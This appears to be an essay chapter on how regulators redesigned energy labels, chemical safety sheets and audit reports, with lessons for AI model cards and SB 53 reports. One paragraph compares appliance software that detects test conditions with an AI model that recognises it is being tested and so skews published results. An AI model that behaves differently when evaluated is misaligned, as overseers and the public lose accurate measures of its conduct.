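The plus signs appear to have weakened the label. When Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen asked German consumers to choose between televisions, the consumers gave less weight to energy efficiency when the label had classes above A than when it ran from A to G. The choices were hypothetical, but the result fits common sense, since the difference between A+ and A+++ looks smaller than the difference between A and C.

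*Framework for energy efficiency labelling* (Wilson, 2017) describes the European Commission's July 2015 proposal to return energy labels to the A–G scale. Parliament and the Council agreed on the regulation in July 2017. The first new labels, for products including refrigerators, dishwashers and washing machines, reached shops in March 2021, a little under six years after the proposal.

The change needed careful timing because the same refrigerator could be an A+++ on the old label and a C on the new one. If shops displayed a mix of old and new labels, a shopper might compare one refrigerator's old grade with another's new one. For four months before the switch, manufacturers had to supply shops with both labels. Shops could not display the new label before the official date, and then had 14 working days to replace all the old ones.

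### How the next reset works

The regulation also has a rule for deciding when to reset a label again. The Commission has to review a label if it estimates that either of these conditions holds, and if it expects the technology to keep improving:

- 30 per cent of the units sold in the EU are in class A
- 50 per cent of the units sold are in classes A and B together

Suppose people in the EU buy a million dishwashers in a year. If 320,000 are in class A, the first condition is met. If 200,000 are in A and 310,000 in B, the second is met, because together they make up 51 per cent. If 290,000 are in A and 190,000 in B, neither is met, although the two classes make up 48 per cent of sales.

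Meeting a condition starts a review but does not guarantee a reset. The Commission has up to 36 months to study the market and present its results, along with a draft of new rules if it thinks they are needed. Manufacturers and shops then need time to prepare, so a label that became crowded in 2030 might stay crowded until 2034 or later.

When the Commission introduces a new scale, it leaves class A empty to delay the next reset, aiming for at least ten years to pass before most models reach that class. If it expects especially fast progress, it leaves B empty too. This also gives manufacturers a higher grade to aim for.

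The rule's ten-year aim concerns models, but its conditions for a review concern units sold. One very popular dishwasher in class A could therefore trigger a review even if nearly all the other models were in C. Counting sales seems sensible, because the purpose is to help shoppers distinguish the products they actually buy. However, the Commission then needs sales figures, which are not among the technical details that manufacturers must enter in the EU's product database.

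If neither condition is met within eight years, the regulation also requires the Commission to find out what, if anything, has kept the label from working. For the first reset labels, the eight years run out around the end of 2027. The reset rule is still largely untested, because nobody will know before 2031 whether the scale lasts the intended ten years.

Rescaling energy labels would put some heating equipment at a disadvantage. Under the old label, the best gas and oil boilers could reach class A, and higher classes were reserved for systems using renewable energy. On a new A–G scale, an efficient gas boiler would drop several grades. Legislators wanted to keep encouraging people to buy the better boilers, so they let the Commission rescale these labels later but required it to adopt the new rules by August 2030.

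Two other provisions concern problems that AI developers also face. Manufacturers should not install software that detects test conditions and changes how the appliance performs. An AI model that recognises a test has a similar effect on the published result, even if its developer did not intend this. If a software update makes an appliance less efficient than its label indicates, the customer should be told and allowed to refuse it. Customers who use an AI model through an online service often can't refuse an update.

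A reset rule for AI benchmarks would have to work much faster. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, half the time the Commission has for a review alone. A body maintaining benchmarks could likewise agree in advance on when a test counts as too easy, but it would need a replacement ready before that point.

### Chemical safety sheets in a fixed order

A chemical safety sheet describes a product's dangers to the people who work with it. Since the 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had required manufacturers to supply these sheets and employers to make them available. OSHA specified what information the sheets had to contain but not its order, and manufacturers used many different layouts.

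The necessary facts could therefore be present but hard to find. Suppose a worker gets solvent in their eyes. One manufacturer's sheet puts the first-aid instructions at the top of the first page, while another's puts them on page four, after the toxicology. A colleague looking for them loses time, and may take several minutes to realise that a sheet has none.

In the 1990s, an American standards organisation published a voluntary 16-section layout for chemical safety sheets, and many companies used it. The United Nations adopted a similar layout in 2003 as part of a worldwide system for classifying and labelling chemicals. OSHA proposed following the UN system in 2009 and made it compulsory through *Hazard Communication* (2012). It expected the change to make the information better and more consistent, and to reduce companies' costs. A company selling the same solvent in several countries,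 for example, would no longer need a different sheet for each.

Each sheet now has the same 16 headings in the same order:

| Sections | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The product and supplier, the hazards, the ingredients |
| 4–6 | First aid, firefighting, cleaning up spills |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage, exposure limits and protective equipment |
| 9–11 | Physical properties, stability, toxicology |
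| 12–15 | Environmental effects, disposal, transport, other regulations |
| 16 | Other information, including the date of the last revision |

On a chemical safety sheet, the information needed in an emergency comes near the beginning, and first aid is always in section 4. OSHA does not enforce sections 12 to 15 because other agencies are responsible for those subjects.

The rule also standardised the warnings. Under the UN system, manufacturers classify a chemical's hazards by set criteria, and each category has its own wording. According to an OSHA fact sheet, the container label must carry a signal word (either "Danger" or "Warning"), a pictogram, a hazard statement and a precautionary statement. Two manufacturers of the same solvent should therefore describe its danger in similar terms. This consistency may matter more than the order of the sections. Frontier developers have no equivalent,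 since each sets its own threshold for when a model is dangerous.

OSHA required employers to train workers on the new safety sheets by 1 December 2013 and gave manufacturers until June 2015 to adopt the format. The 2015 deadline came almost six years after the American proposal and twelve years after the UN adopted its system.

There was strong evidence of problems with the old chemical safety sheets, though much of it concerned accuracy and comprehension more than layout. In the 1990s, Kolp and colleagues had experts check 150 sheets for accuracy on health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. Only 11 per cent were accurate on all four. In a separate test, literate workers understood only about 60 per cent of the safety information.

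A fixed order does little about either problem. If a manufacturer wrongly believes that a chemical is harmless to the lungs, it can enter that claim under the correct heading. The sheet then looks as complete as an accurate one, and perhaps more trustworthy than a disorganised document with the same mistake. Standard warnings may help workers understand the dangers, but much of section 11 still requires some knowledge of toxicology. The most certain benefits are that workers can find a subject quickly and notice when a manufacturer has left it blank.

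AI cards would benefit in the same ways. Their section names vary widely, and a common order would at least let readers see which developers had written nothing about topics such as outside testing.

OSHA has also kept the format up to date. Further amendments to the contents of the sheets took effect in July 2024, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The twelve years between revisions is a long interval, but manufacturers know which version applies.

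### Audit reports with one paragraph that varies

Listed companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their annual accounts and publish a report stating whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these audits. The US report was in essence a pass/fail judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, does not accept failing reports, so almost all reports had identical wording, as a PCAOB board member explained in *Statement on Adoption of an Auditing Standard on the Auditor's Report*.

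This wording concealed differences that matter a great deal to investors. Suppose two manufacturers each report a profit of $100 million. One has sold its goods and received the money. The other has based its profit on an estimate that a long contract will cost $2 billion to complete. If the work costs 5 per cent more, the extra $100 million will wipe out the profit. The second company's auditor might have spent weeks examining the estimate, but both companies would have received the same few paragraphs from their auditors.

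The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017) notes that the auditor's report had changed little since the 1940s, although companies had become more complex and relied more on estimates. Commissions had been discussing changes since at least 1978. A government advisory committee recommended a fuller report in 2008, and the PCAOB began work in 2010.

At first, most auditors and companies opposed adding details about individual companies to audit reports, arguing that this information should come from the company itself. Investors answered that they wanted to hear from the auditor, the independent expert whose work was supposed to protect them. The larger accounting firms later accepted the idea with some changes, but companies and the directors on their audit committees, who oversee the audit, mostly remained opposed. The PCAOB consulted the public in 2011,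 2013 and 2016 and received 491 letters.

Under the new standard, the auditor must describe every "critical audit matter". According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017), this is an issue that meets three conditions:

1. The auditor discussed it with the audit committee, or should have done.
2. It relates to figures or disclosures that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably care about them.
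3. It required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor.

The auditor has to explain what made the issue difficult and how the audit dealt with it. For the manufacturer with the $2 billion contract, the auditor might explain that the profit depended on forecasts of labour costs and that the auditor had compared earlier forecasts with the actual costs.

Some commenters wanted the PCAOB to limit auditors' choice of topics to the accounting policies and estimates that management had already disclosed. An auditor would then never have been the first to publish a fact about the company. The PCAOB rejected this because investors were interested in a wider range of subjects. Under a similar rule for AI, outside evaluators could comment only on the risks that the developer had chosen to put in its card.

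The PCAOB adopted the standard in June 2017, and the SEC approved it that October. It applied to the largest companies for financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019 and to most others from December 2020. Newly listed companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies" are exempt, as are most investment funds. Britain, the EU and the international standard setter had already introduced similar requirements to report "key audit matters". The American change took nine years from the start of the project, even with those examples to follow.

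### From a new statement to a routine one

Auditors soon began to report fewer critical audit matters. According to PCAOB figures cited in Intelligize's *No CAM Do*, the average number in a large company's report fell about 15 per cent, from 1.69 in 2020 to 1.43 in 2022. The share of reports with only one rose from 49 per cent to nearly two-thirds. For smaller companies, the average fell from 1.23 to 1.12 in a single year.

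The drop in reported matters does not prove that auditors are making less effort, because the pandemic made many forecasts unusually uncertain in 2020 and some of those difficulties had presumably passed by 2022. But auditors also have little reason to report a second matter, since an extra disclosure might annoy the client or be used against them in court. Once most reports have only one matter, reporting three also makes the client look unusually risky.

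The subjects of these matters also tend to repeat. Ideagen's *Critical audit matters A five-year review*, which covers more than 47,000 matters, found that revenue recognition (deciding when a company may count a sale) was the most common, at 17 per cent. This could mean that many companies find it difficult, but Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs*, quotes an advisory group of investors that studied the reports and suspects that auditors reuse subjects because unusual ones might reveal something management would rather keep private.

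The group's main complaint is that auditors seldom disclose what they found. An investor may learn that the auditor tested a forecast, but not whether the forecast seemed cautious or optimistic. Under the standard, an auditor "may describe" the outcome but doesn't have to. The investors want the PCAOB to make this disclosure compulsory.

The group also chose three reports from 2024 as the most useful, according to Ho's *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*. In the report on Rolls-Royce, the auditor stated that management's estimates for long-term contracts were materially appropriate. In the report on Compass, a catering company, the auditor explained how it had tested uncertain tax estimates. Both companies are British, and the investor who nominated Compass thought British reports were better because they often included conclusions and figures. The third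 report, on Boeing, was American and unusually specific. The group chose from only 20 nominations covering 11 companies, so its choices are better evidence of what these investors like than of the average quality of reports in either country.

Even the British reports seem to be becoming more routine. *Back to where it started?* (2024), a study in the *International Journal of Auditing*, found that over several years they became more similar to the previous year's report on the same company and to reports on comparable companies, and contained more boilerplate. Some repetition from year to year is reasonable, since a difficult ten-year contract will probably stay difficult, but that would not explain why reports on different companies were becoming more alike. The auditing standards also expressly instructed auditors to avoid stock wording.

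The American rule may change again, but slowly. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the PCAOB's new leaders had dropped almost all of its pending projects. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time* reports that the board then asked whether it should research the falling number of critical matters and how useful they are. Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*, a letter from a corporate finance executives' group, encouraged the board to check whether readers find them useful. The investors hope such a review will lead to more detailed disclosures, though companies may want the number reduced.

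The risk summaries that large AI developers publish under California's SB 53 could become routine in the same way if developers start each one from last year's text.

### What the regulators could compel and check

In all four fields, a body with legal power had to make companies change. The table gives the main change, how long it took and how an outsider might check that a company has complied.

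| Format | Change | Formal start to first compulsory use | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition Facts panel | New line for trans fat | Petition in 1994, in force in 2006 | Test the food in a laboratory |
| EU energy label | Return to A–G, with a rule for later resets | Proposal in 2015, in shops in 2021 | Test the appliance by a standard method |
| Chemical safety sheet | 16 sections in a fixed order | Proposal in 2009, compulsory for manufacturers in 2015 | Glance at the headings; an expert must check the contents |
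| Audit report | Description of critical matters | Project begun in 2010, in force in 2019 | Compare with the auditor's private files |

Mandatory disclosure worked best where outsiders could check the information. Any laboratory can measure the trans fat in a biscuit, so manufacturers that wanted to report less had to change the recipe. Investors can't see an auditor's files, so they can't tell whether a report that lists one critical audit matter should have listed three. They depend on the auditor to volunteer more, which explains why the rule on critical audit matters has been the easiest to follow without revealing much.

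The energy label is the clearest case of lock-in among the four. A manufacturer could not sensibly have relabelled its A+++ refrigerator as a C while competitors kept their plus signs, even if everyone agreed that the A–G scale was clearer. The problem was milder for chemical safety sheets. Any manufacturer could adopt the voluntary 16-section layout on its own, but workers benefited fully only when every sheet in the building followed the same order.

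Existing labeling rules were an obstacle to manufacturers that wanted to list trans fat early. In 2002, before the final rule, the FDA offered to consider overlooking violations by these manufacturers, presumably because the existing panel did not allow the extra line. AI developers can still add whatever headings they like, but a compulsory format could limit that freedom if legislators defined its headings too rigidly.

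The legal power to revise a format therefore matters as well as the power to impose it. In 1990 Congress authorised the FDA to add or remove nutrients by regulation, so the agency could add trans fat and later added sugars to the panel without a new law. The European Commission can reset energy classes in a similar way. Changing the list of items in SB 53's release report would require a new law.
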